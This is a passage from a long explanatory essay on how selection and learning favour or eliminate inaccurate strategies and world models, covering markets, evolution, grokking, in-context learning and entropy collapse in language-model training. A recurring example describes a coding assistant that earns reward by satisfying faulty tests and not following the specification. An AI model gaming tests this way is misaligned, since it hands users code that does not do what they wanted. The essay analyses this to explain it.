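He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, where the penalty would otherwise grow without limit and dominate training. This doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because every reward at a given threshold is multiplied by the same positive number. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a small model trained this way increased its abstentions from about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy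 of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. It had learned to respond to the threshold, though its accuracy still fell short of the 90% requested.

### Copies that share the same luck

Log growth becomes the test again when selection copies whole agents and all the copies face the same luck. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, study a population whose members each choose once between actions a and b. In 60% of generations, everyone who chose a has three offspring and everyone who chose b has none. In the other 40% it is the reverse. Offspring inherit their parent's probability f of choosing a, so a large population with that probability grows by a factor of 3f or 3(1 − f). Its average log growth is

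ln 3 + 0.6 ln f + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

Apart from the constant ln 3, this is the expected log score of a forecaster who reports f, so it peaks at f = 0.6. Individuals who always choose a average 1.8 offspring, compared with 1.56 for those who choose it 60% of the time. But a population whose members always choose a dies out in the first generation that favors b.

This can take many generations. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Brennan and Lo (2012) simulated a version where the first action succeeds 75% of the time. Starting from ten individuals, the type that always chose that action had grown to about 16 million by generation 13, when the type that chose it 75% of the time numbered 31,149. The first type died out in generation 14, and the second had reached 174 million by generation 25. The numbers imply that each type had its own sequence of good and bad generations,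 so the two did not face identical conditions. The first type was also lucky to last 13 generations, since the chance of that was about 2.4%.

Brennan and colleagues apply the model to lineages of AI agents, such as successive copies of one system. In their example, the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. A lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time. Any other division lowers log growth per generation by its relative entropy from 80/20. A lineage whose copies all complete the task lasts five generations on average.

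This kind of selection can favor accurate frequencies even if no copy holds an accurate belief. The 80% describes the lineage, and an individual copy might always do the same thing without representing any odds. The frequencies also depend on what the environment rewards, which may not be what its designers wanted.

The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that all copies share the same luck. If each copy's outcome were independent, good and bad luck would average out within every generation, and always completing the task would be best. If luck is shared in half of all generations, it is best for 88% of copies to complete the task, and if it is shared in a tenth of them, 97%. The second assumption is that a copy that takes the wrong action leaves no successors. If copies that wrongly completed the task still left a fifth as many successors as successful ones, always completing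 it would again be best. Ordinary policy gradient training doesn't copy and discard whole agents, so the model describes it less well than it describes a developer who keeps the versions that did well and drops the rest.

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in an environment with 144 situations, each with its own frequency of rewarding the task. Some networks learned with the log score to predict which action the environment would reward. Others learned by policy gradient to repeat actions that had earned a reward. Both kinds received the same information about the environment. When the predicting network could learn from all past experience, it came close to the true frequencies, and a lineage acting on its probabilities would lose only 0.0011 in log growth per generation. The reward-trained network moved toward always taking the more often rewarded action. Its loss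 was 1.1 and still rising, enough to fall behind by a factor of three every generation. But the log score alone was not enough, since a predicting network that learned only from its latest observation kept shifting toward recent outcomes and lost 0.13.

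## How long do inaccurate strategies last during training?

The market theorems describe what happens given unlimited time, but training runs are finite. An inaccurate component that would eventually vanish may still have most of the influence when training ends. Easley and colleagues worked out how long inaccurate traders last when everyone in the market is learning, and their results also apply to finite periods.

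For a trader, regret is the shortfall in log growth of wealth against the best fixed division of the investment in hindsight. Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some, because chance makes a slightly different division turn out best. Easley and colleagues show that it averages about (S − 1)/2 in a market with S states, or 0.5 with two, however many rounds pass. Two traders in the same market share the same benchmark, so it cancels when we compare them:

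ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) after T rounds = Rⱼ(T) − Rᵢ(T) + ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) at the start

Here Rᵢ(T) is trader i's regret after T rounds. If two traders start with equal wealth and one now has 2 more units of regret, that trader has about a seventh of the other's wealth. So a trader survives only if their regret stays within some constant of every rival's.

This is a stricter test than the usual one in machine learning, where an algorithm succeeds if its average regret per round goes to zero. Learners whose regrets grow as ln T and 2 ln T both pass that test, but in a market, the second would have a thousandth of the first's wealth after 1,000 rounds.

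### An error of five percentage points

Suppose a Bayesian's list of models leaves out the truth, and the closest model on it is off by ε, which with two outcomes is just the error in the probability. After settling on that model, the Bayesian has a relative entropy of at least 2ε² per round, or 0.005 when ε is 0.05. If the rival's regret after t rounds is f(t), the inaccurate Bayesian can expect to hold more than half the wealth until about the round τ that solves

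f(τ) = 2ε²τ + R

where R is the regret of a trader who knows the truth. Easley and colleagues give upper bounds on τ that leave out constant factors. The last column solves the equation itself for ε = 0.05 and R = 0.5.

| Rival's regret | Order of the bound | Order at ε = 0.05 | Solution for one such rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/ε² | 400 | At most 220 rounds (a Bayesian with three equally likely models, one of them true) |
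| Logarithmic | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | About 1,340 rounds (regret of ln t) |
| Square root | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 | About 40,000 rounds (regret of √t) |

The inaccurate Bayesian does well at first because it converges quickly, while a slower rival is still making bad bets. In one simulation, the true probability was 0.7 and the Bayesian considered only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The rival chose among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 using a standard algorithm that favors options that have done well or rarely been tried. The rival held almost all the wealth by the second half of the million rounds, but in the first 10,000 the Bayesian held half of it about half the time.

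Easley and colleagues note that where payoffs add up, slow learners need not die out unless past performance affects future capacity. With exponential weights it does, because a component's total reward determines its weight. Suppose the coding assistant starts with 99% of its weight on the accurate rule, which is to follow the specification, and the learning rate is 0.1. Satisfying the tests earns 0.05 more reward per task, so the log ratio of the weights shifts by 0.005 per task in favor of that rule. After 500 tasks, the accurate rule still has 89% of the weight. The two rules have equal weight after about 920 tasks, and after 2,000 the accurate rule has 0.4%. The rewards are the same throughout, so the length of training determines which rule has more weight at the end.

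Selection in real markets may be slower still. Yan calibrated a model of investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate and found selection "excessively slow." A simple calculation suggests why. If an asset's yearly growth is normally distributed with 18% volatility, an investor who overestimates the average by two percentage points has a relative entropy of 0.02²/(2 × 0.18²), or about 0.006 per year. If both investors have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, the mistaken investor would take about 370 years to fall from equal wealth to a tenth of an accurate investor's. Raising the mistaken investor's discount factor by 0.7% would reverse the outcome, consistent with Yan's finding that slight differences in preferences can let a badly mistaken investor dominate.

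### When the world changes

Fast convergence becomes a weakness if the true probabilities shift. Suppose state A occurs 75% of the time for 600 rounds and 25% of the time for the next 300. A Bayesian considers only these two probabilities and initially thinks them equally likely. Each of the first 600 rounds moves the log odds toward 75% by 0.55 on average, so the weight on 25% falls below 10⁻¹⁴³. After the shift, the log odds move back at the same speed. The Bayesian would need another 600 rounds to return to even odds, and its regret would grow by about 0.55 per round in the meantime. Easley and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that a single shift can make regret grow in proportion to the total number of rounds.

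Their remedy is to add 1/t² to every model's weight after the Bayesian update in round t, then rescale the weights to sum to one. At round 600, the second model's weight is at least about 1 in 360,000, and the Bayesian recovers in about 23 rounds instead of 600. The additions shrink quickly enough that the total loss from keeping wrong models stays bounded in a stable world. With n stable periods, regret grows only as n ln T.

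This doesn't help if the truth was never among the Bayesian's hypotheses. One proposed fix for that case is to run a no-regret algorithm alongside the Bayesian and switch to it permanently if the Bayesian falls too far behind. Small random errors in updating are also a problem, even if the errors average zero. If a Bayesian overweights new evidence relative to old by 10% in half of all rounds and underweights it by 10% in the rest, each pair of opposite errors multiplies the weight of old evidence by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 200 rounds, old evidence typically counts for only 37% of what it should. The Bayesian's beliefs never settle, and a rival that converges to the truth eventually takes all the wealth.

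### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

Researchers have observed strategies replacing one another inside small neural networks. They trained these networks only to predict correct answers under the log score, so the results are more relevant to selection during learning in general than to reinforcement learning.

One such replacement happens in grokking, where a network fits its training data perfectly but fails on new examples until much later in training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to do well on the rest.

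Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network's parameters and found that it turned each number into rotations around a circle, at five frequencies, and combined the rotations to get the answer. They then measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only those frequencies, or without them. The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually switched to using the rotations on the training pairs, but its performance on new pairs hardly changed. Performance on new pairs improved suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorized.

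Both strategies answer the training questions correctly, so accuracy on those questions can't explain the switch. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general rule replaces the other strategy because it is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same confidence from smaller parameters. The log score rewards ever greater confidence in the right answers, which requires larger parameters. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, so training favors the more efficient strategy.

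A memorizing circuit needs larger parameters for every example added to the training data, while a general rule doesn't. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that below some critical amount of data, memorizing would be more efficient, and a network that had already learned a general rule would switch to memorizing. They took networks that had mastered the addition task and continued training them on a small subset of the same pairs. Below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to near zero, however strong the weight decay was. They also trained 200 networks on amounts of data slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six ended up with middling accuracy on new pairs, as if neither strategy had fully replaced the other.

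In these experiments, memorization's early lead only delayed the outcome, which depended on efficiency, a form of simplicity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still explains grokking this way. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favors small parameters.

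An early lead can decide the outcome when the candidates are about equally good. The rotation method can use many frequencies, but Ding, Guo and colleagues found that only three to five survived training (*Survival of the Fittest Representation*, 2024). The stronger a frequency was in the network's random starting parameters, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. To test whether the early lead was the cause, they changed the starting strength of single frequencies. Those that started far above the others nearly always survived, and those that started far below rarely did. The surviving frequencies also depended on one another, since the network failed with any single one and needed three to bring its loss close to zero.

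### In-context strategies that come and go

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the parameters. It can appear early in training and later disappear. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines this in a two-layer transformer that labeled images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labeled characters and then a new image of one of them. The network could copy the label of the matching character, which is in-context learning, or use the label it had usually seen with that character in training and look for it in the prompt.

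Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to see which strategy the network was using. The network would give the swapped label if it was copying and the usual one if it was remembering. Copying came first, and both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. Over that period the balance shifted toward remembering, which eventually took over.

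Remembering replaced copying because the two images of a character usually differed, which made them harder to match. When Singh and colleagues made the images identical, copying was as accurate as remembering and persisted, including in a larger network with 12 layers. Accuracy on the training task therefore determined which strategy lasted. The network relied on copying at first because it learned copying faster, but copying never appeared if remembering had already fully formed.

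Learning the winning strategy, remembering, also made the losing one, copying, easier to learn. On data that allowed only copying, a new network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to remembering. Both strategies use nearly the same second layer, so learning one builds part of the other.

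Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a similar replacement with an equation much like the one for wealth. In one of their tasks, a transformer sees colored balls drawn from one of D urns and predicts the next color. A memorizing strategy assumes that the urn is one of the D urns used in training. A generalizing strategy allows for any mix of colors. After N training steps, the log odds of the first strategy against the second are

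γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's average loss is on the training urns, and ΔK measures how much more complex that strategy is. The constants γ and α describe how fast the network learns, and a third constant adjusts the measure of complexity. In a market, the simpler strategy would be like a trader who starts with more money, and the memorizing strategy would be like one who makes better bets. The better bettor's advantage grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the memorizing strategy's advantage grows more slowly than the number of training steps.

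Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = [ΔK/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity gap makes the generalizing strategy last four times as long. Adding urns makes memorizing more complex and can also reduce its advantage in prediction, so the switch to memorizing is delayed more than proportionally. With enough urns, the network might never switch. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to 11 training runs without looking at the networks' parameters. In the urn task, the equation's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' predictions. The equation also did well on two other kinds of task.

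The simpler strategy thus led early in training, and the strategy that was more accurate on the training urns led later. This is the reverse of grokking, where the memorizing circuit had no lasting advantage on the training data. The memorizing strategy's accuracy doesn't extend to new urns, so longer training made the networks better at predicting the training urns and worse at predicting new ones. Wider networks also memorized more readily, and the fitted equation accounted for this with a smaller penalty on complexity.

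### Loss of diversity in language models

In reinforcement learning of large language models, researchers can rarely identify the competing strategies. They often track entropy instead, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) are:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of its next token. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, the entropy of one search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every choice were between two tokens, the less likely token's probability would have fallen from about 4.7% to 1.3%. *What Broke & Why* attributes the fall to a feedback loop in which reward makes successful outputs more common, so the model tries fewer alternatives and has fewer chances to find a better one. Ordinary policy gradient adds to this by favoring components that are already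 common.

Accuracy gains can stall as models stop exploring, according to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Researchers disagree about the main reason exploration declines. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites evidence that the limit on how far one update can change the policy, repeated updates on the same outputs, and a lack of variety in the training data all contribute. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead emphasizes random variation that builds up over a long run and degrades the distribution the model is trained toward.

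Entropy falls when a model correctly abandons bad strategies, but also when it settles too soon on a mediocre one that happened to be common, so a fall alone doesn't show whether accuracy or an early lead decided the outcome. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, tries to separate the two cases by treating a lasting fall in entropy as a collapse only if reward has also stopped improving. Training then resumes from a version saved before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping probabilities spread out.

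The entropy bonus serves the same purpose as the small weights that Easley and colleagues add to every model, but it is less precise. Their learner has a short list of models and can easily keep each one available. A language model has no such list, so the bonus makes unlikely tokens more common whether or not they belong to a useful strategy. Because this can disrupt training that is still going well, *Long-MDR* uses the stronger bonus only after a collapse.

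## When does earning reward require an accurate model of the world?

A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. Reward shapes this model only through the system's behavior, so a system that earns the maximum reward may still have a badly wrong model, as long as the errors never change what it does.

### Models that are right only about value

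Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong such a model can be. They consider systems that plan by estimating how much reward will follow from each state of the world. The model supplies a reward r for each action and a probability for each possible next state s′. If v(s′) is the current estimate of what the next state is worth, and γ is a discount factor, the planner's new estimate for the present state is the average of

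r + γv(s′)

over the actions its policy might take and the next states the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value estimates, if this calculation always gives the same result with either model.

Suppose a courier can take a bridge or a tunnel. A delivery earns 10 points if the route is clear, 6 if traffic is slow and 2 if it is jammed. The courier's model is wrong about both routes.

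| | Clear | Slow | Jammed | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, truth | 50% | 0% | 50% | 6 |
| Bridge, courier's model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| Tunnel, truth | 0% | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| Tunnel, courier's model | 25% | 0% | 75% | 4 |

The courier correctly takes the bridge, and the errors in its model never lower its score. Yet the model assigns zero probability to both outcomes that actually occur on the bridge. In a complete market, a trader who bet on these beliefs would lose everything on the first crossing.

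Now suppose that some trips carry a passenger who will catch a train only if the road is clear. The bridge is clear half the time and the tunnel never is, but the courier's model puts the chance at zero for the bridge and 25% for the tunnel. The courier therefore takes the tunnel, and the passenger always misses the train. A model that gave both routes the right value on both kinds of trip would have to contain the true probabilities, because a route's two average values are enough to determine its three probabilities, which must add up to 100%.

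Grimm and colleagues proved that as the set of policies and value estimates grows, fewer models are value equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. This can take many estimates. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, a model has 39,600 probabilities that can vary freely. Getting ten value estimates right for every action can still leave 36,000 of them undetermined, even if no estimate is a weighted sum of the others.

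Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage for systems with limited capacity. Suppose the courier has room for only one of two simplified models of the bridge. The first gives a 40% chance that the bridge is clear and a 60% chance that it is jammed. Its relative entropy from the truth is 0.02, but it values the bridge at 5.2, below the correct value of 6. The second gives a 5% chance of clear, 90% of slow and 5% of jammed. Its relative entropy is 2.3, but it values the bridge correctly. The usual method of fitting a model to observed outcomes would pick the first. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind whose model learns to predict rewards, values and moves instead of board positions.

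Earning reward requires even less than value equivalence, because a choice depends only on which action has the higher value. A courier who thinks the bridge is clear 60% of the time and otherwise jammed will overvalue it on both kinds of trip, but will still choose the right route every time. This error could change the choice only if the options were close in value. The main theorems supporting the need for accurate world models concern agents that face many such close choices.

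### Agents that must adapt to change

Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities.

The proof infers the agent's model from the points where its decisions switch. Suppose treatment is worthwhile if a patient's chance of having a disease is above 60%. A doctor knows that a fraction q of the patients on a ward come from a group in which everyone has it. If the chance for the other patients is p, the chance for a patient picked at random is q + (1 − q)p. If the doctor starts treating everyone when q passes 50%, then 0.5 + 0.5p = 0.6, so the doctor is acting as if p were 20%. An observer could find out how a drug affects the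 disease by giving it to every patient and then repeating this procedure.

If the agent always decides optimally, this method recovers the full causal structure behind its reward, except in rare cases where the numbers happen to cancel. If the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible by a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the method may miss weak causal links.

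The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, and that it copes with changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it covers diagnosis but not driving a car.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Medical records might show that a disease and a symptom occur together without showing which causes the other. A system trained on these records could diagnose well until doctors started using a drug that suppresses the symptom. Richens and Everitt accept that a simple reward signal may not be enough, since no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine.

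### Agents that must reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents whose actions do affect the world. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state are fixed. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal, either a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

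Suppose a robot's push opens a door 30% of the time. The robot has to push ten times, closing the door again whenever it opens, and bet in advance on whether the door will open more than r times or at most r times. If r is 2, "more than 2" is the better bet, with a 62% chance. If r is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65% chance. A competent robot therefore switches bets between 2 and 3, which shows that the door opens on about three pushes in ten. More pushes give a more precise estimate. Richens and colleagues build goals of this kind for every state and action, and show that the agent's choices determine each probability P to within

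√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, where P is 0.3, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Sub-goals in sequence | δ = 10% | δ = 50% | δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent that does reasonably well on very long tasks, compared with the best possible agent, must have an accurate model, even if it usually fails. But it can be badly wrong about rare events. If the true probability P is one in a thousand, n is 101 and δ is 10%, the bound allows an error of nearly 0.005, almost five times P. The agent might think a rare accident is impossible, or several times as likely as it is.

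The result does not hold for agents that consider only the next step. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to work, and it would choose the same action whether the chances were 51% and 49% or 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from its choices.

They also tested the method on agents that had learned from random wandering in an environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions because there were some goals they never achieved. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which an agent still did well on average.

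The theorem's proof covers only fully observable environments and deterministic agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these conditions. The theorem also concerns information in the policy, and doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. The method recovers an implied belief, which may not match any single representation inside the agent.

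### Does fitness beat truth?

Perception researchers have a similar debate about natural selection. Hoffman, in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, argues that accurate perceptions generally die out in competition with equally complex perceptions tuned to fitness. The main support for this is the "fitness beats truth" theorem.

*Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework* describes the two strategies the theorem compares. The truth strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each sensation, treats it as certain, and picks the option whose state has the highest fitness. The fitness-only strategy averages fitness over all the states that could have caused the sensation.

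Suppose an animal chooses between two territories. The first looks red, which means a 40% chance of an ideal amount of water, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance each of drought and flood, both worth nothing. The second looks blue, which means a 60% chance of a supply worth 6 points and a 40% chance of one worth 5. An animal using the truth strategy compares 10 with 6 and chooses red, which earns 4 points on average. An animal using the fitness-only strategy compares the average payoffs, 4 and 5.6, and chooses blue.

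If an animal can have |X| different sensations, the theorem puts the probability that the fitness-only strategy strictly beats the truth strategy at

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

or more, a formula that *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* also uses. This is 78% for ten sensations and 99.8% for a thousand. The probability is taken over all possible fitness functions and prior beliefs, as if nature had drawn them at random.

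But the truth strategy gets the probabilities wrong, because it treats the red territory as certain to have ideal water when this is false 60% of the time. An animal that kept the true probabilities of all the states and averaged their fitness would choose blue, like the fitness-only animal. The theorem therefore shows that acting on a single best guess reduces fitness, not that having accurate probabilities does. Hoffman's side can still reply that the fitness-only animal does equally well without representing the water at all, so selection doesn't favor the accurate animal either.

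Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) show in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* that randomly chosen fitness functions almost never preserve structures in the world, such as the order from less to more. With ten amounts of water and ten possible levels of fitness, only about one function in 108,000 never falls as the amount of water rises. This result is much less worrying if real needs are not random. An animal with several needs also can't tune its perception to just one of them.

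Martínez objects in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019) that Hoffman's argument relies on a greatly oversimplified picture of how information connects an agent to the world. An animal that has to combine several kinds of information to find out what is useful does best by first working out the objective facts.

Changing needs can have a similar effect. Suppose foods contain 0, 1, 2 or 3 units of salt, all equally common, and an animal's eyes can distinguish only two colors. If 1 or 2 units are always worth three points and the other amounts nothing, the best eye shows one color for 1 and 2 and the other for 0 and 3. An animal with this eye earns three points by choosing the first color, while one whose eye separated low amounts (0 and 1) from high ones (2 and 3) would average 1.5. But suppose the animal is short of salt half the time, when each unit is worth a point, and has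 too much salt the other half, when each unit below three is worth a point. Both of the first eye's colors now average 1.5 units, so an animal with that eye averages 1.5 points. With the eye that separates low from high, it averages 2.5.

Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, similarly found that organisms with at least partly accurate perception do better once Hoffman's model includes changes in the environment. The accuracy is only partial because the better eye still can't tell 2 units from 3.

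### Good predictions from wrong maps

Tests on neural networks show how little accuracy a narrow task can require. Most of these networks learned by predicting the next item in a sequence, not from reward, but both kinds of training raise the question of which errors hurt performance. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, start with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column has 1,000 rows, a program that has no model of the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

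They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One network was trained only on shortest routes. Almost all of its turns were legal, and it found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. Another was trained on random walks through the city. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of each network's turns with random legal ones, and counted how often the full ride was still valid.

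| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The random-walk network was larger and had much more training data. But a network of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest routes also failed, completing only 3% of rides when 10% of turns were detours. That network had about a third as much data as the random-walk network, so the difference in training data may explain part of the gap.

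Judged by its directions, even the random-walk network appeared to have a poor map, but *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found an accurate one inside it. When two routes led to the same place with the same destination, the network often allowed different continuations. When Vafa and colleagues drew the streets implied by its directions, they got an impossible tangle. Yet from the network's internal activity, Beckmann and colleagues could identify 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time, compared with 17.1% of intersections for the same-sized network trained on varied shortest routes.

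*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that a probe can suggest a world model is sound when it isn't. Beckmann and colleagues therefore also changed the network's internal record of its position. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move usually fitted the new position. They traced its mistakes to overlap between the representations of different intersections. Long rides that were still far from their destination were very rare in training, and on these the signal for the true position weakened and a wrong intersection could take its place. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

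Intersections with the same legal moves tended to have similar representations, so confusing them often did no harm. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. The boards these networks reconstructed often had some pieces wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. As with the courier's model, most of their errors made no difference to the task.

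The same paper tested whether a network trained to predict orbits learns Newton's law of gravity. A transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One depended only on a planet's mass, not its distance from the sun.

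*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned only roughly which bins were next to each other. The paper's new networks were given the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a little noise during training. A network given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). A network given only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly (0.999). The network given 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selection for accurate predictions would therefore have favored it, even though it represented the force less accurately.

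### Tasks as securities

A new task can expose a learner's error, much as a new security can expose a trader's false belief in an incomplete market. Traders can hold a false belief without losing money as long as nobody can bet on it. For the courier, the train passengers are like a second security. Deliveries alone test one average of the three road conditions, but deliveries and passenger trips together can test every difference between them. In the taxi experiments, the shortest routes never tested the network's predictions after a wrong turn, while random walks tested its predictions on many more of the city's streets and sequences of turns.

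*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also emphasizes what the training data cover. In Othello, a network trained on random games passed tests of whether it treated the board consistently, but one trained on championship games did not. People write mainly about what they find worth describing, so according to the review, models trained on human text are likely to have something closer to a collection of partial, partly inconsistent descriptions of the world than a complete model of it.

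A new task removes an error faster when the task comes up more often. Suppose catching the train is worth 10 points and one trip in 100 has a passenger. The accurate model earns 5 points more on those trips, or 0.05 per trip overall. The coding assistant gained the same advantage per task from satisfying the tests, so with the same learning rate and starting weights, the accurate model also needs about 920 trips to match the inaccurate model's weight. If one trip in 10,000 has a passenger, it needs about 92,000. Learning can remove the error only if an accurate model is available to select.

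Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, address this second problem. They point out that reward teaches a language model which actions earn reward, but little about what those actions do. So they also trained the model to predict how its environment would respond, using the same attempts it was learning from by reward. This improved results on three sets of agent tasks. Training on these predictions penalizes many more errors than the final reward does, including errors that haven't yet affected any choice. But it still tests the model only on situations that its own actions lead to.

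## When does a false belief earn more than a true one?

The coding assistant that satisfies faulty tests may have a false belief about what users want, or it may have a true belief and follow a rule of passing the tests anyway. Both versions earn 100 points per hundred tasks. In general, an agent that is free to choose its decision rule loses no reward by having true beliefs.

Suppose an agent's false beliefs lead it to some action after each possible piece of evidence. A second agent with the same evidence and accurate beliefs could simply take the same actions, and would earn the same. It could also choose the action with the highest expected payoff under the true probabilities, and no other way of responding to the evidence earns more on average. ("True" here means the probabilities that the evidence justifies. A lucky guess can beat these in any single case.)

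A false belief can therefore earn more only if it offsets another defect the agent can't fix, or if it affects the outcome other than through the agent's choices. The first case occurs in Blume and Easley's 1992 model, where a trader's inaccurate belief canceled an excessive taste for risk.

### Unequal costs of error

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, set out error management theory, which holds that if one kind of mistake has regularly cost more than another, natural selection should favor a bias toward the cheaper one. In their example, an animal sees something that may be a snake or a stick, and sticks are nine times as common. Suppose that moving away from a stick costs one unit and ignoring a snake costs 50. The animal should then move away whenever

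p(evidence | snake) / p(evidence | stick) > (0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 50) = 0.18

It should do so even if the evidence is five times as likely to come from a stick, which leaves about a 2% chance of a snake.

This calculation is about when to act, and an animal can move away from a probable stick without believing it is a snake. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true," which doesn't distinguish acting as if something were true from believing it. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that a biased decision rule is enough to produce biased behavior.

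A smoke alarm shows the difference. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed fire does 50. Out of every 1,000 times the sensor detects something, 800 are steam (0.1% chance of fire), 180 are light smoke (5%), and 20 are thick smoke (60%). Here are three possible designs.

| Estimate of the chance of fire | Rings above | False alarms | Missed fires | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
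| Accurate | 50% | 8 | 9.8 | 498 |
| Accurate | 2% | 179 | 0.8 | 219 |
| Odds overstated 50 times | 50% | 179 | 0.8 | 219 |

Lowering the threshold to 2% leads to ten times as many errors but less than half the total loss. Overstating the odds of fire does exactly as well, because it raises the estimate for light smoke from 5% to 72%, so the alarm rings on the same occasions as it would with the lower threshold.

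The two designs differ once the estimate has a second use. Suppose it also controls sprinklers, which save 50 units in a fire and do 25 units of water damage otherwise, so they are worth turning on when the chance of fire is above one third. The accurate estimate turns them on only for thick smoke, while the overstated one also turns them on for burnt toast.

McKay and Efferson conclude that error management theory can explain biased beliefs only if it also assumes that something prevents accurate ones. The calculations might be too demanding for brains, for example. They illustrate this with an approaching sound, where being ready too early is better than being ready too late. It is best to have an accurate estimate of the arrival time and a habit of preparing early. But if the estimate must be wrong, too early is better than too late.

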